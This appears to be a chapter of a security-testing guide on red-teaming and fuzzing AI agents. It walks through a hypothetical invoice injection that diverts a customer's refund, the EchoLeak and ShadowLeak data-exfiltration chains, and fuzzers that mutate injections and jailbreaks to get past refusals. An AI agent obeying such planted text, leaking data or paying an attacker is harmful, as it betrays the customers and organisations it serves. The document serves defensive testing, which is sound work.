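Suppose the tester writes in the hidden line that the customer's card has closed and gives a different account for the refund. The agent replies, "I see your card has closed." On its own, this mistake is trivial, because the agent has only treated a claim in a document as fact and the customer can correct it.

The refund account number determines where the money goes. The agent copies the new account number from the invoice into its tool call, and the refund service checks the amount and the order but not the destination. The £40 goes to the seller, while the innocent customer who uploaded the invoice receives a friendly message. Each step looks acceptable to the person responsible for it, because the parser extracted all the text, the model used information from a document, and the refund service paid an approved amount on a genuine order.

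To link the weaknesses, a tester asks what an attacker could do next with each odd result. The final demonstration has to run through the whole system, because links that work separately may still fail in combination. For example, the theft won't work if the agent shortens long account numbers. The testers run the demonstration between two accounts of their own. They record the invoice, the extracted text, the tool call and the payment side by side, so that each team at the retailer can see its own part.

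Kroll describes another worrying combination in an AI agent that answered a company's support line. The agent identified callers by asking about their past transactions and could also reset their passwords, so it had access to both the security answers and the accounts they protected. Kroll warns that a successful injection could disclose the transactions, but does not report taking over an account. Kroll also says the design fitted the client's risk tolerance because human staff had used the same process for years. That seems generous, since a caller can probably make many more attempts with a machine than with a clerk before arousing suspicion.

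### Advising on repair and testing again

The testers now have to recommend which step of the attack to block. The best repair is to remove the agent's permission to change where refunds go. The model could still accept false invoices, but a seller could no longer use that mistake to redirect a refund. The retailer could instead instruct the model to ignore account numbers in documents, but that would only lower the attack's success rate. Making the parser drop invisible text would help only until someone used visible text, as Kroll's testers did.

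Customers with expired cards will now have to wait for a member of staff. The tester should say so, because a developer who discovers the problem later may quietly restore the permission.

The retest covers the original attack, new wordings of it, and other routes to the same goal, such as a delivery note. The testers also repeat the honest requests from the start of the engagement, since a repair can break ordinary refunds. According to NeuralTrust, OWASP's manual pairs each confirmed attack with a way of detecting it and turns successful attacks into tests that run again after later changes. For this attack, the retailer could set an alert for any refund that goes to an account other than the one that paid. The testers keep the results and version numbers from before and after the repair.

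### EchoLeak: a real chain in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025, researchers at the start-up Aim Security found a chain of weaknesses in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Outlook, Word and Microsoft's other office programs. They named it EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711. An outsider could email an employee and make Copilot leak confidential data from the employee's files or messages, without the employee clicking on anything.

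Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how the attack passed one safeguard after another. Microsoft had a classifier to catch injected instructions, but the email read like ordinary business correspondence and got through. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, its retrieval software fetched the email along with internal documents. Copilot followed the email's instructions and placed confidential data inside a web address in its answer. An output filter should have removed the address but did not catch the format it was written in. The employee's software tried to load the address automatically, as it would a picture. Browser rules blocked requests to unfamiliar sites but allowed requests to a Microsoft service that would fetch outside addresses, and the data left through that service.

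In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, the software developer Simon Willison attributes the problem to a combination of private data, malicious text and a way to send data out. Testers can look for this combination while still reading the diagrams. The support agent reads order records and customers' PDFs, so testers still need to find out whether its replies can include links or pictures that load from other sites.

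EchoLeak was apparently not the first known use of prompt injection to extract data from an AI system in production, though Reddy and Gujral call it that. Willison writes that he had already seen similar attacks in a dozen products, and *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier one in Copilot, which researchers discovered in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. In the earlier attack, an email made Copilot collect data from the victim's inbox and hide it in a link, but the victim had to click the link. EchoLeak was new because it needed no click, so a retest that only replayed the 2024 attack would probably have missed it.

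Microsoft took about five months to fix EchoLeak. Goldman (2025) reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that the company tried to fix it in April, then found further problems in May. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told her that five months was very slow, partly because it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain a new kind of flaw to them. Microsoft thanked Aim, said the flaw had not affected any customers, and promised additional defences.

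The flaw's record in GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, includes a CISA assessment that lists no exploitation. The record also gives two severity scores: 9.3 out of 10 (critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (high) from the US National Vulnerability Database. Microsoft assumed that the damage extends beyond the flawed component and that an attacker could alter some data, while the lower score includes neither assumption.

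Customers did not have to install a fix, because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers. The same was true of a later Copilot flaw, according to Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*. Customers therefore have little choice but to trust that the vendor's repair works or test the service again.

### How much the testers can see

Gruss told Goldman that Aim spent about three months working out how Copilot functioned. The retailer has bought two weeks of testing, so the amount of information it gives its testers matters a great deal. Japan AISI distinguishes three levels of access by what testers know in advance.

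| Access | What the testers have | What they can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | Only what an outsider could see or find out | Silent failures, and permissions that they never happen to trigger |
| Grey box | Some inside knowledge, such as the system prompt and a list of tools | Faults in the parts they can't see, and tools missing from the list |
| White box | Detailed knowledge, which may include source code, system prompts and logs | Behaviour that the code doesn't predict, and how hard the attack would be for an outsider |

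Without logs, a tester can miss a successful attack or report one that didn't happen. In the invoice attack, the chat window shows only that a refund is on its way, so a black-box tester who doesn't control the receiving account might record a pass. The agent might also say it has refunded £500 when it has made no tool call, and the same tester might wrongly report a theft.

Access to the system prompt and source code mainly saves the tester time. If the £100 limit appears in the prompt and nowhere in the refund service's code, a white-box tester can spot the weakness in minutes. She still has to attack the running system to learn how often an attacker can get the model to exceed the limit. Documents can also be out of date, so a tester who relies on the diagram may miss a tool that someone added last week.

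The attacks testers can see also depend on whose logs they get. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when a user had connected it to Gmail. The research agent sent the stolen data from the provider's systems, so a company monitoring its employees' browsers and computers might have seen nothing. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August.

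For a short engagement, white-box access seems the better default. Criminals can spend months on a target, and Japan AISI lists attacks that extract the system prompt, so the retailer can't count on keeping its prompt secret. Some clients object to giving testers the source code because a real attacker wouldn't have it, and a black-box test does give a better idea of how much work an outsider would face. The testers could spend the first day or two without the files, to see how far an outsider gets, and then open them.

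### Microsoft's experience with more than 100 products

In January 2025, Microsoft's AI red team published eight lessons from testing more than 100 of the company's generative AI products, including applications and plug-ins as well as models.

Several of the lessons support this way of working. The team advises testers to start from what a system can do and where people use it, since the same model failure may be trivial in one product and dangerous in another. It also found that attackers don't need to compute gradients, the calculations on a model's internal parameters that guide many academic attacks. Simple methods often work, especially when they exploit several parts of a system together. The team also found that language models amplify existing security risks as well as adding new ones. One video-processing application had a vulnerability that a tester would have been unlikely to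 find by typing prompts alone. It used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool, with a known flaw that an attacker could exploit to make the server send requests on the attacker's behalf.

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) divides red teaming into model evaluation, implementation testing, infrastructure assessment and analysis of how the system behaves while running.

Microsoft's paper doesn't report what share of the products had serious flaws, how often each attack worked, how many hours the testers spent or how many fixes held. It has no comparison group, so it can't show that this team's methods find more flaws than another team's would. The team worked for the company whose products it tested, and it chose which cases to publish. Its lessons are judgements that deserve weight because the testers have unusually broad experience, but the 100 products can't be used to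 estimate how common these weaknesses are.

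## How does an automated fuzzer search for failures?

A human tester reads each reply from the support agent before deciding what to try next. A fuzzer uses a rule to make that decision, so it can run unattended. Barton Miller's original fuzzer had almost no rule and ignored inputs that didn't crash the program. Modern fuzzers use those inputs to decide what to try next, and most research on fuzzing AI-enabled systems concerns which of them are worth following up.

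### The loop

A fuzzer needs a target, an oracle and at least one seed, which is a starting input from which it makes variants. It then repeats these steps:

1. Choose a seed from the pool.
2. Mutate it, which means making a changed copy.
3. Run the target on the copy.
4. Apply the oracle. If the result counts as a failure, save the copy as a candidate finding for someone to confirm.
5. If it doesn't, measure whether the run did anything that no earlier run had done.
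6. If it did, add the copy to the pool. Otherwise, discard it.
7. Return to step 1 until the budget runs out.

Suppose the target is the parser that extracts text from customers' PDFs, and it rejects any file that doesn't begin with the four characters %PDF. A random file would pass this check about once in 4.3 billion (256^4) attempts. But if the parser checks the characters one at a time, a file with the right first character gets slightly further into the code than the others. The fuzzer keeps that file and varies the second character until it is also right, which takes about 256 attempts, and then moves on to the third. If each attempt changes only the character it is working on, the fuzzer passes the check after about 1,024 (4 × 256) attempts. In practice, a tester would use a real PDF as the seed, but the same process gets the fuzzer past the many later checks.

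Coverage measures how much of the target a test has exercised, or how many kinds of attack it has tried. Fuzzers for ordinary software commonly use branch coverage, which counts the branches in the code, such as the two sides of an if-statement, that at least one input has triggered. Each branch does something different, so an input that reaches a new one has a reasonable chance of revealing a new bug.

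A black-box fuzzer sees only the target's outputs. A greybox fuzzer also records a little about each run, such as which branches it took. A white-box fuzzer analyses the code and calculates an input that should reach a particular branch, which can be very effective but is slow on large programs. For human testers, the same terms describe what the tester knows in advance. OSS-Fuzz, a widely used greybox fuzzing service for open-source software, has found over 10,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in 1,000 projects, according to *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026).

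### What changes when the target contains a model

Flipping a few bits in a PDF can produce a file that no person would think of making, but in a sentence it usually produces a typo, which a language model will ignore. A fuzzer for language models therefore has to change the meaning of its inputs, and most use a second language model to do it.

Each run is also far slower and more expensive. A conventional fuzzer may run a small parser thousands of times a second, but an agent can take a minute or more to finish a task, and the owner pays for every word it processes. The fuzzer may therefore be limited to a hundred runs. Because the agent's behaviour is partly random, a variant that seems at step 6 to have triggered new behaviour may have done so by luck.

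Early work on predictive models looked for something inside the model to measure in place of code branches. DeepXplore (Pei, Cao, Yang and Jana, 2017) used neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons (small units of calculation) that at least one test input had activated above a threshold. To detect failures, it compared several models trained for the same task and flagged inputs on which they disagreed. TensorFuzz (Odena, Olsson, Andersen and Goodfellow, 2019) kept an input if the network's pattern of activity was unlike any already recorded.

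Neuron coverage is a weak measure because activating a neuron doesn't necessarily change what the model does. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) found that increasing coverage produced tests that caught fewer defects and looked less natural. These methods also need access to the model's internals, which a retailer that rents its model doesn't have.

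GPTFuzzer applies the loop to language models, searching for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content it should refuse. A language model writes new versions of existing prompts, and a tree search chooses which to develop further. Zhang and colleagues argue that this and similar tools are limited because they are black-box, so they get no feedback on how an attack failed, and because they rely on general operations such as expanding, shortening or rephrasing a prompt. A well-trained model may treat an injected instruction as suspicious if it has nothing to do with the user's request, however the fuzzer phrases it.

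### AgentFuzz: getting text to dangerous code

Agents often have tools that run code or query a database. If a developer passes the model's output to one of these operations without checking it, an attacker who can steer the model may be able to take over the server. Security researchers call the dangerous operation a sink.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, built AgentFuzz to find such flaws. They describe one in a popular open-source agent that had three search tools. One tool checked its input for a certain keyword and, if the keyword was there, passed part of the input to eval, a Python function that runs text as code. To exploit this, an attacker had to write a request that made the model choose that tool and pass it both the keyword and the attacker's code. The developers have since fixed the flaw.

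AgentFuzz analyses the agent's source code to find every call to a dangerous operation, known as a sink, then traces back through the functions that lead to it. Developers tend to give functions descriptive names, so a language model can read the names along that path and write a request, called a seed, that should make the agent use those functions.

After each run, AgentFuzz gives the seed a score:

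F = 0.5S + 0.5D − P

S is a language model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how closely the functions that ran match the route to the sink. D is 1/x, where x is the shortest distance in the code between anything that ran and the sink. P is a penalty of 0.2 for each time the fuzzer has chosen this seed and 0.1 for each time it has chosen the same route, so that it doesn't keep returning to the same seeds and routes. For example, a seed might have a rating of 8 and a distance of 2. If the fuzzer has chosen that seed once and its route three times, the seed's score is 4 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 3.75.

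With these weights, the rating can contribute 5 points, while the distance contributes at most 0.5, for a seed one step from the sink, so the rating almost entirely determines the total score. Liu and colleagues have good reason not to rely on distance, because Python agents often choose which function to call while they are running. An analysis of the code may therefore find no route to the sink. AgentFuzz then treats the distance as infinite.

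AgentFuzz has two mutation methods and lets a language model choose between them. If the agent used the wrong tool, the model rewrites the request to better describe the right one, using a record of earlier attempts to avoid repeating mistakes. If the agent used the right tool but the text failed a check in the code, AgentFuzz calculates what text would pass, as a white-box fuzzer would, and replaces the corresponding words in the request. For the eval flaw, it would insert the missing keyword.

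AgentFuzz's oracle monitors the sinks. The fuzzer plants a harmless command, such as one that prints the number 1, and reports a failure only if the command reaches a sink, which is almost as clear a sign of failure as a crash.

Liu and colleagues tested 20 open-source agents, each with over 1,000 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of popularity. AgentFuzz spent up to five minutes on each of 828 sinks and reported 34 previously unknown flaws in 14 agents. The researchers checked all 34 by hand and exploited every one, although 14 required extra wording to get past the model's defences. The search took 69 hours of processor time, or about two hours per flaw, and cost no more than about $7 per agent in model fees. Liu and colleagues report 23 official CVE entries for these flaws in their abstract and 27 later in the paper.

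An evaluation of AgentFuzz compared it with LLMSmith, which looks for routes to sinks mainly by analysing the code. LLMSmith reported 342 flaws, of which only 10 were real. It also missed 25 flaws, 16 of them because it recognises only three kinds of sink.

The claim that AgentFuzz finds 97% of flaws is much less convincing, because AgentFuzz itself found nearly all of the 35 flaws in the comparison. A check of 83 sinks where it had reported nothing is a better guide. One had a real flaw, which an attacker could trigger only by sending two messages in the same conversation. If that sample is typical, AgentFuzz missed about ten flaws in total, but one case in 83 is so little evidence that the true number could be anywhere from one to about fifty.

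The researchers also switched off parts of AgentFuzz to see which ones mattered. Without mutation, it still found 25 flaws using only its first requests. With stock attack prompts in place of its own seeds, it found 19. It found 26 when it chose seeds at random and 27 when it chose them by distance alone, so choosing by distance was hardly better than choosing at random. Most of AgentFuzz's success seems to come from reading the code and writing a sensible first request.

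*Autonomy Comes with Costs* uses a similar method to find requests that make an agent use up its memory or other resources. Its fuzzer, AgentDoS, found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of 20 open-source agents.

### ChainFuzzer: flaws that need several tools

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a patch for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a file, saves it and runs it. Each step is reasonable, but together they let whoever wrote the file run code on the user's machine. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) argues that testing one tool at a time misses most flaws of this kind.

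ChainFuzzer looks for tools that contain a sink, then traces back to other tools that could pass data to them. The data can move directly, as when a search returns a web address that the next tool downloads, or through something stored, such as a file or database record. A language model then discards chains that no realistic task would produce. In 20 open-source agents with 998 tools in total, this left 2,388 chains.

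ChainFuzzer then tries to make the agent follow each chain. It compares the intended chain with what the agent did and uses the difference as feedback. For example, if the agent never saved the file, a language model adds that step to the request and changes as little else as possible. ChainFuzzer accepts a request only after the agent has followed the whole chain five times in a row, a sensible precaution against lucky runs. In a sample of 200 chains, agents followed the intended chain in 27% of runs with the first version of the request and 95% with the repaired version.

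ChainFuzzer then inserts the attack, either in the user's message or in outside content that a tool reads. If the model refuses to pass the attack on, the fuzzer keeps the request as it is and mutates only the harmful part by splitting, encoding or reformatting it. The oracle, the check for whether an attack succeeded, depends on the sink. For a database query, it looks for an effect such as unexpected extra rows. For a shell command, it checks only whether the attacker's text influences what reaches the sink.

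With GPT-5.1 running the agents, ChainFuzzer reported 365 flaws in 19 of the 20, and 302 of them needed more than one tool. This took 68 hours and about 121 million tokens. Wu and colleagues compared the fuzzer only with weaker versions of itself, which found 63 flaws without the chains, 96 without the repaired requests and 132 without the mutated attacks.

ChainFuzzer's total of 365 flaws is more than ten times AgentFuzz's 34, even though 13 agents appear in both studies. Better searching probably explains only part of the difference. ChainFuzzer identified only 199 tools with sinks, so it must have counted some of them more than once, presumably because more than one chain reaches the same sink. Repairing one tool might therefore fix several of the 365 flaws. Wu and colleagues also don't report that the agents' developers confirmed any of the flaws.

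In a test on 100 flaws, mutation raised the share of attacks that worked from 18% to 89%. But the researchers drew that sample from flaws that ChainFuzzer had already confirmed with mutation switched on, so the success rate with mutation was almost bound to be high.

### VeriGrey: new behaviour instead of new code

AgentFuzz and ChainFuzzer wouldn't detect the theft in the retailer's support agent, where a seller's doctored invoice diverts a refund, because no dangerous code runs and the refund tool works as its developers intended. Zhang and colleagues designed VeriGrey to find failures like this, in which the agent uses working tools for an attacker's purposes.

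They argue that branch coverage is a poor guide to an agent's behaviour because the important choices happen inside the neural network, not in the code around it. Their example is a coding agent that can read a file or overwrite it. The program around the model handles both choices the same way, by looking up the tool the model named and calling it. A fuzzer that measured that program's branches would record no new coverage when the agent switched from reading files to overwriting them.

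The example is slightly oversimplified, since the two tools must contain some different code, and a fuzzer could measure that too. The order of the calls supports their argument better, because two runs could cover exactly the same branches in a different order. An agent that opens a web page and then reads a secret file may be doing its job, but if it reads the file first, it may be sending the secret to a thief.

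VeriGrey records the sequence of tool calls that each variant produces. If the sequence is new, the fuzzer adds the variant to the pool. It then decides how many new variants to make from that one, counting one for a new tool, one for a new step from one tool to another, and one for a new sequence overall.

The fuzzer mutates injections using a method Zhang and colleagues call context bridging. A language model rewrites the injected text so that the attacker's task appears to be a necessary part of the user's task. The model also receives the previous failed attempt and the resulting tool calls. The next version needs a better pretext if the agent ignored the injection, or clearer instructions if the agent tried to comply but failed.

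Most of the tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office, a messaging service, a travel agency and a bank. Each attacker's goal in AgentDojo comes with a human-written check, such as whether the agent sent a particular email, and this check is the oracle. The researchers gave each fuzzer up to 100 runs of the agent on each of 97 user tasks. They then calculated the share of the attacker's goals that the agent carried out at least once:

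| Model | Black-box fuzzer | VeriGrey |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 70.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.8% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 67.6% | 81.7% |

The black-box fuzzer may have been a weak baseline. Zhang and colleagues wrote it themselves, based on AgentVigil, whose code wasn't public. Their version mutates every seed once, while AgentVigil uses a tree search to find promising seeds. *AGENTVIGIL* reports a 71% success rate for the original tool on AgentDojo, about the same as VeriGrey's result with GPT-4.1. VeriGrey's real advantage could therefore be smaller than the table suggests. However, the two tests may have used different models and budgets, so the similar rates don't show that the tools are equally good.

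Context bridging, which VeriGrey uses when writing its attacks, improved the success rate more than the greybox feedback the tool is named for. With GPT-4.1, the success rate fell from 70.7% to 44.0% without context bridging, and to 59.6% without the feedback. The feedback was more important for the hardest goals, where it doubled the success rate from 21.6% to 43.3%. These goals tend to need many steps, so it helps to keep failed attempts that get the agent to do something new.

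The choice of fuzzer can also change how effective a defence appears. One common defence repeats the user's request after every tool call to keep the model's attention on it. On a subset of AgentDojo, this cut the black-box fuzzer's success rate from 41.2% to 17.4%, but VeriGrey's only from 69.7% to 65.2%. Limiting the agent in advance to the tools the task required cut VeriGrey's rate much further, to 17.4%.

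Zhang and colleagues also tested two real products. On one, Google's coding agent Gemini CLI, VeriGrey achieved nine of ten harmful goals and the black-box fuzzer achieved six. In one case, VeriGrey twice got the agent to try to steal private keys, but the agent failed. Each attempt used a new command, and eventually one worked. All ten goals were tested on the same bug-fixing task, so the result may not hold for other kinds of work.

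The other product was OpenClaw, a personal assistant that users extend with downloadable skills. The researchers took ten malicious skills from its public registry and wrote a check for each. Only one worked in its original form. VeriGrey found working variants of eight to ten of the skills, depending on the model, with up to 20 runs per skill.

### Five iterations on the support agent

A simplified version of VeriGrey could search for the refund theft on a test copy of the retailer's system. The fuzzer keeps the customer's request for a £40 refund the same and changes only the hidden text in the seller's invoice. The oracle checks whether the money arrives in an account the testers control.

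The seed is a plain instruction to pay that account. The agent ignores it, fetches the order and the refund policy, and refunds the customer's card. The fuzzer records this sequence as *order, policy, refund* and compares runs only by the names of the tools. The testers reset the customer's order after every run.

| Iteration | Hidden text | Tool calls | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The seed with more urgent wording | order, policy, refund | Discard, because the sequence isn't new |
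| 2 | The seed with a claim that the customer's card has closed | order, policy, payment details, refund | Keep, because the agent used a new tool |
| 3 | Variant 2 with a claim that a manager has approved the change | order, policy, hand over to staff | Keep, because the agent used another new tool |
| 4 | Variant 2 with clearer details of the new account | order, policy, payment details, refund | Discard, because iteration 2 had the same sequence |
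| 5 | Variant 2 rewritten so that the refund seems to depend on the new account | order, policy, payment details, refund | Save as a candidate finding, because the money reached the testers' account |

Variant 2 failed because the agent looked up the customer's card and paid it as usual. But the agent used a new tool, a new step between tools and a new sequence, so the fuzzer made three variants of variant 2, and the third succeeded. A black-box fuzzer would have recorded iterations 1 and 2 as identical failures, with no basis for preferring the second.

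New behaviour isn't always progress. In iteration 3, the fuzzer kept the variant even though the agent passed the case to a member of staff, which a thief would want to avoid. The fuzzer can also make the opposite mistake. In iteration 4, it discarded the variant because its sequence matched an earlier one. It would have done the same if the agent had told the customer that his card seemed to have closed and then paid it anyway, which a human tester would have recognised as a near miss.

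A fuzzer that compared the details of each call as well as the tool's name would keep more of these near misses. But it would also treat every slightly different search phrase as new, filling its pool with trivial variants.

### AutoPI: counting the techniques that work

Once a fuzzer has found one successful attack, it can easily produce a hundred more by rewording it. The retailer would know that its agent is vulnerable, but not whether other kinds of attack also work. In *AUTOPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) propose reporting technique coverage, the share of known injection techniques that succeed at least once. They use a published taxonomy that divides prompt injection into 6 classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. The classes include obscuring the text, faking its source, applying social pressure and inventing a fictional scenario.

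Their argument for covering every class of attack starts by defining R(c) as the share of scenarios in which a system withstands the best attacker who uses only class c. The system's real robustness is the lowest R(c) over all classes, since an attacker will use whichever class works best. A test that tries only some classes finds the lowest R(c) among those, so it may greatly overestimate the system's robustness but can't underestimate it.

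Even an automated attacker that may use every technique might not try each one properly. Damianakis and Psounis cite results for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which withstood a general automated attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts. When the attacker could only insert fake turns of conversation, the model withstood it in 36%. The general attacker would have done better by concentrating on that technique.

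AutoPI is a black-box tool, though it can read the agent's visible replies and tool calls. For each scenario, it tries AgentDojo's stock injection, then has a language model write one injection for each of the 132 sub-techniques. If one of these fails, AutoPI revises it up to three times using another model's diagnosis of the failure, for at most 529 attempts per scenario. AgentDojo's own checks serve as the oracle that determines whether an injection succeeded, so an automated judge's errors can waste attempts but can't create false successes.

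Using an agent running Qwen3.6-35B, an openly available model, as the target, Damianakis and Psounis compared this full sweep with a version of AutoPI that only revises the stock injection. They also compared it with other automated attackers, including PIMiner, which builds a library of strategies in advance, and the attacker from Climbing the Hill, which is trained against increasingly robust models.

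| Attacker | Scenarios in which it succeeded | Techniques that worked, out of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, full sweep | 42.9% | 31 |
| AutoPI, stock injection only | 68.2% | 20 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 |

The success rates come from runs that gave each attacker roughly the same amount of computation or less, while the technique counts come from longer runs. Climbing the Hill succeeded about twice as often as the full sweep but was far more repetitive, and over 99% of its successful injections included a claim of authority. GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, also narrowed to a few strategies when OpenAI trained it against a single defender.

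The comparison may favor AutoPI, which gets its ideas from the same taxonomy used to score it. Damianakis and Psounis tested for this. With 98 successes from each attacker, the full sweep's lead over PIMiner shrank to 22.9 techniques against 20.4. On a measure of variety that doesn't use the taxonomy, PIMiner did as well or better over the full set of scenarios, although AutoPI led on those that the stock injection couldn't break. AutoPI's attacks are probably more varied than its rivals', but by a smaller margin than in the table.

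The results on a more robust model, Claude Haiku 5.5, include too few successes to support much of a conclusion. AutoPI succeeded in 6 of 97 scenarios, PIMiner and Climbing the Hill in 5 each, and the stock injection alone in 4. AutoPI's reported 20% to 50% advantage in success rate is therefore a difference of one or two scenarios.

The retailer's choice depends on what it wants to learn. If it only needs to know whether someone can steal a refund, it should use the attacker with the highest success rate. If it has just trained its agent to distrust claims of authority, more attacks based on authority won't show whether other tactics would work, so the full sweep would be more useful.

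### Parsers, loaders, interfaces and serving software

Much of an AI-enabled system is ordinary software, and conventional fuzzing works on it as well as on any other software. The PDF parser is a natural place to start because customers can send it any file. A tester would collect some real invoices as seeds, let a greybox fuzzer alter them, and run the parser on the altered files with a memory checker. The checker reports when the parser reads or writes outside the memory it has reserved, even if it doesn't crash.

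The program that loads a model from disk also needs fuzzing. A model file consists mostly of numbers, with a header that describes how many there are and how to arrange them. If the loader uses a false size from the header without checking it, it may write past the end of the memory it has allocated, and an attacker who supplies the file might be able to run code. The tester should use a tiny model as the seed, so that each run is quick and more of the mutations hit the header instead of the numbers.

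Checking only for crashes is again too crude a way to detect failures in interfaces. A fuzzer can send the refund service negative amounts, missing fields and repeated requests, and the tester can add a rule that the total refunded on an order must never exceed its price. The serving software, which queues customers' requests and passes them to the model, needs a similar rule that no customer ever receives another's reply. For this test, the tester can replace the model with a small program that returns a fixed answer, which makes thousands of runs practical.

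Language models can also help fuzz ordinary code. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) describes a system in which language models read source code and mark suspicious places for a coverage-guided fuzzer to test. The system found 41 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 19 open-source projects. Maintainers have confirmed 26 and fixed 23.

Conventional fuzzing might also have found the eval flaw that Liu and colleagues described. A tester could have called the faulty search tool directly with varied text, without a language model, and checked whether any of it ran as code. Random text would almost never contain the keyword, but a fuzzer can copy likely keywords from the source code. This test would be faster and cheaper than AgentFuzz, although it wouldn't show whether an outsider could reach the tool by sending the agent a message. The developers would need to know that to decide how urgent the repair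 was, but the repair would be the same either way, because a search tool has no good reason to run its input as code.

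## How is a real failure told from a false alarm?

In the last of the five iterations on the support agent, the fuzzer saved a candidate finding because £40 had reached an account the testers controlled. Few candidates have evidence that clear. A reply may only seem to promise an improper refund, or may contain something that looks like another customer's address. Before the retailer pays for a repair, the testers must establish that the failure happened, that the attack caused it, and how often the attack works.

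### Four kinds of oracle

| Oracle | Use on the support agent | A likely false alarm | A likely miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program that checks for a forbidden action | Compare each refund's destination with the card that paid | A clerk has approved a refund to a customer's new card | The agent reveals an address, which the program doesn't check |
| Pattern matching | Search replies for an invented address planted in another account | The tester typed the address, and the agent repeats it while refusing | The agent translates the address or spells it out |
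| A model acting as judge | Ask a model whether a reply promises a refund that the policy forbids | A refusal that discusses the refund at length | A promise in vague or unusual wording |
| A person | Read the conversation alongside the order and the policy | The reader misunderstands the policy | The reader is tired and skims |

OWASP recommends pairing each attack with its own detection method, and warns that some harmful outputs match no obvious pattern, so a model or a person has to assess them. When a program can check for a failure, such as an agent sending a refund to the wrong card, testers should normally use one, because whether the money moved is a question of fact. But the program detects only failures that someone wrote a rule for. If the rule checks only where refunds go, the agent could refund the right card twice without triggering it. Testers therefore also need to read a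 sample of the runs that passed.

### How model judges go wrong

A model judge can read thousands of replies overnight, but many of its mistakes are false alarms. For *SARSteer* (2025), a paper about models that process speech, people labelled 500 replies without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge had flagged 226 as unsafe, but people considered 43 of those safe. All 43 began with a clear refusal and continued with related but harmless text, such as an explanation of why the request was dangerous. The judge missed only 3 of the 186 replies that people considered unsafe.

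Testers can't count on a judge to err in that direction, though. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) checked its judge against 200 replies that one author had scored by hand. The judge missed about a quarter of the failures, and about a fifth of its alarms were false. The choice of judge can also change the main result. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that measured attack success differed by about 30% between two newer judges on two of its target models.

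The worst results come from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compared four safety judges with human labels on replies to adversarial prompts. When half the replies were harmful and half harmless, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. But people labeled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged, which removed most of the obvious refusals. The harder cases that remained probably explain much of the gap between these results and *SARSteer*'s. They still matter, because they are the ones testers end up reviewing.

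Repeated attempts make false alarms worse, because many evaluations count an attack as successful if the judge flags any attempt. If a judge wrongly flags 1 harmless reply in 100, an attack that never works still has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of counting as a success after 100 attempts. One attack in the study, Best-of-N, sends up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of a prompt. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate. After the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision (the share of flagged replies that are really harmful), it had the lowest. This correction is rough because it removes false alarms but doesn't add the failures the judge missed. Using a panel of judges doesn't solve the problem either, since on some kinds of request almost all the judges agreed on the wrong answer.

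Judges seem to do much better when they can examine what an agent did. In *SynChain* (2026), which studies attacks on agents that operate computers, a judge that used evidence of the agent's actions agreed with people on 96 of 100 runs and raised false alarms on the other four.

All these figures depend on human labels being correct, but human labellers also disagree. For *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect the norms of research integrity, three people labelled 1,000 replies and all agreed on 88.3% of them. They agreed least on replies to covert prompts, and so did the model judges.

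### 312 alarms and 19 confirmed failures

Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, measured how many of a fuzzer's candidate failures survived human review. They started from the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which are documents where the developers describe how each model behaves and how it performed in tests. They extracted 56 safety claims from the parts about self-harm, violence and bias, and judged that a tester could check only 29 of them by sending prompts. Most of the other 27 concerned internal behaviour, or evaluations that an outsider couldn't repeat.

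The researchers took 97 prompts on the same three subjects from SORRY-Bench, a public benchmark of unsafe requests, but these tested only 17 of the 29 testable claims. A benchmark can include prompts about violence without testing what a system card claims about it.

Both models refused more than 95% of the 97 prompts as written. The researchers then used a fuzzer to alter the prompts by swapping words, paraphrasing, adding or deleting adjectives, or replacing one social group with another. They sent 1,836 altered prompts to both models, and three classifiers voted on whether each reply was a refusal. In 312 cases, the model had refused the original prompt but, according to the classifiers, complied with the altered version.

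Three researchers then reviewed each case. They first asked whether the altered prompt still had the harmful intent of the original. If it did, or if this was unclear, they asked whether the model had really complied.

| Answer | Same harmful intent? (312 cases) | Real compliance? (135 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 88 | 19 |
| No | 159 | 94 |
| Unclear | 47 | 13 |
| No consensus | 18 | 9 |

Only 19 cases, or 6.1%, met both conditions. Even if every case the reviewers couldn't settle was a real failure, the total would be 59, or 19%. The 19 confirmed failures came from both models and contradicted 6 of the 9 claims that this kind of test could contradict.

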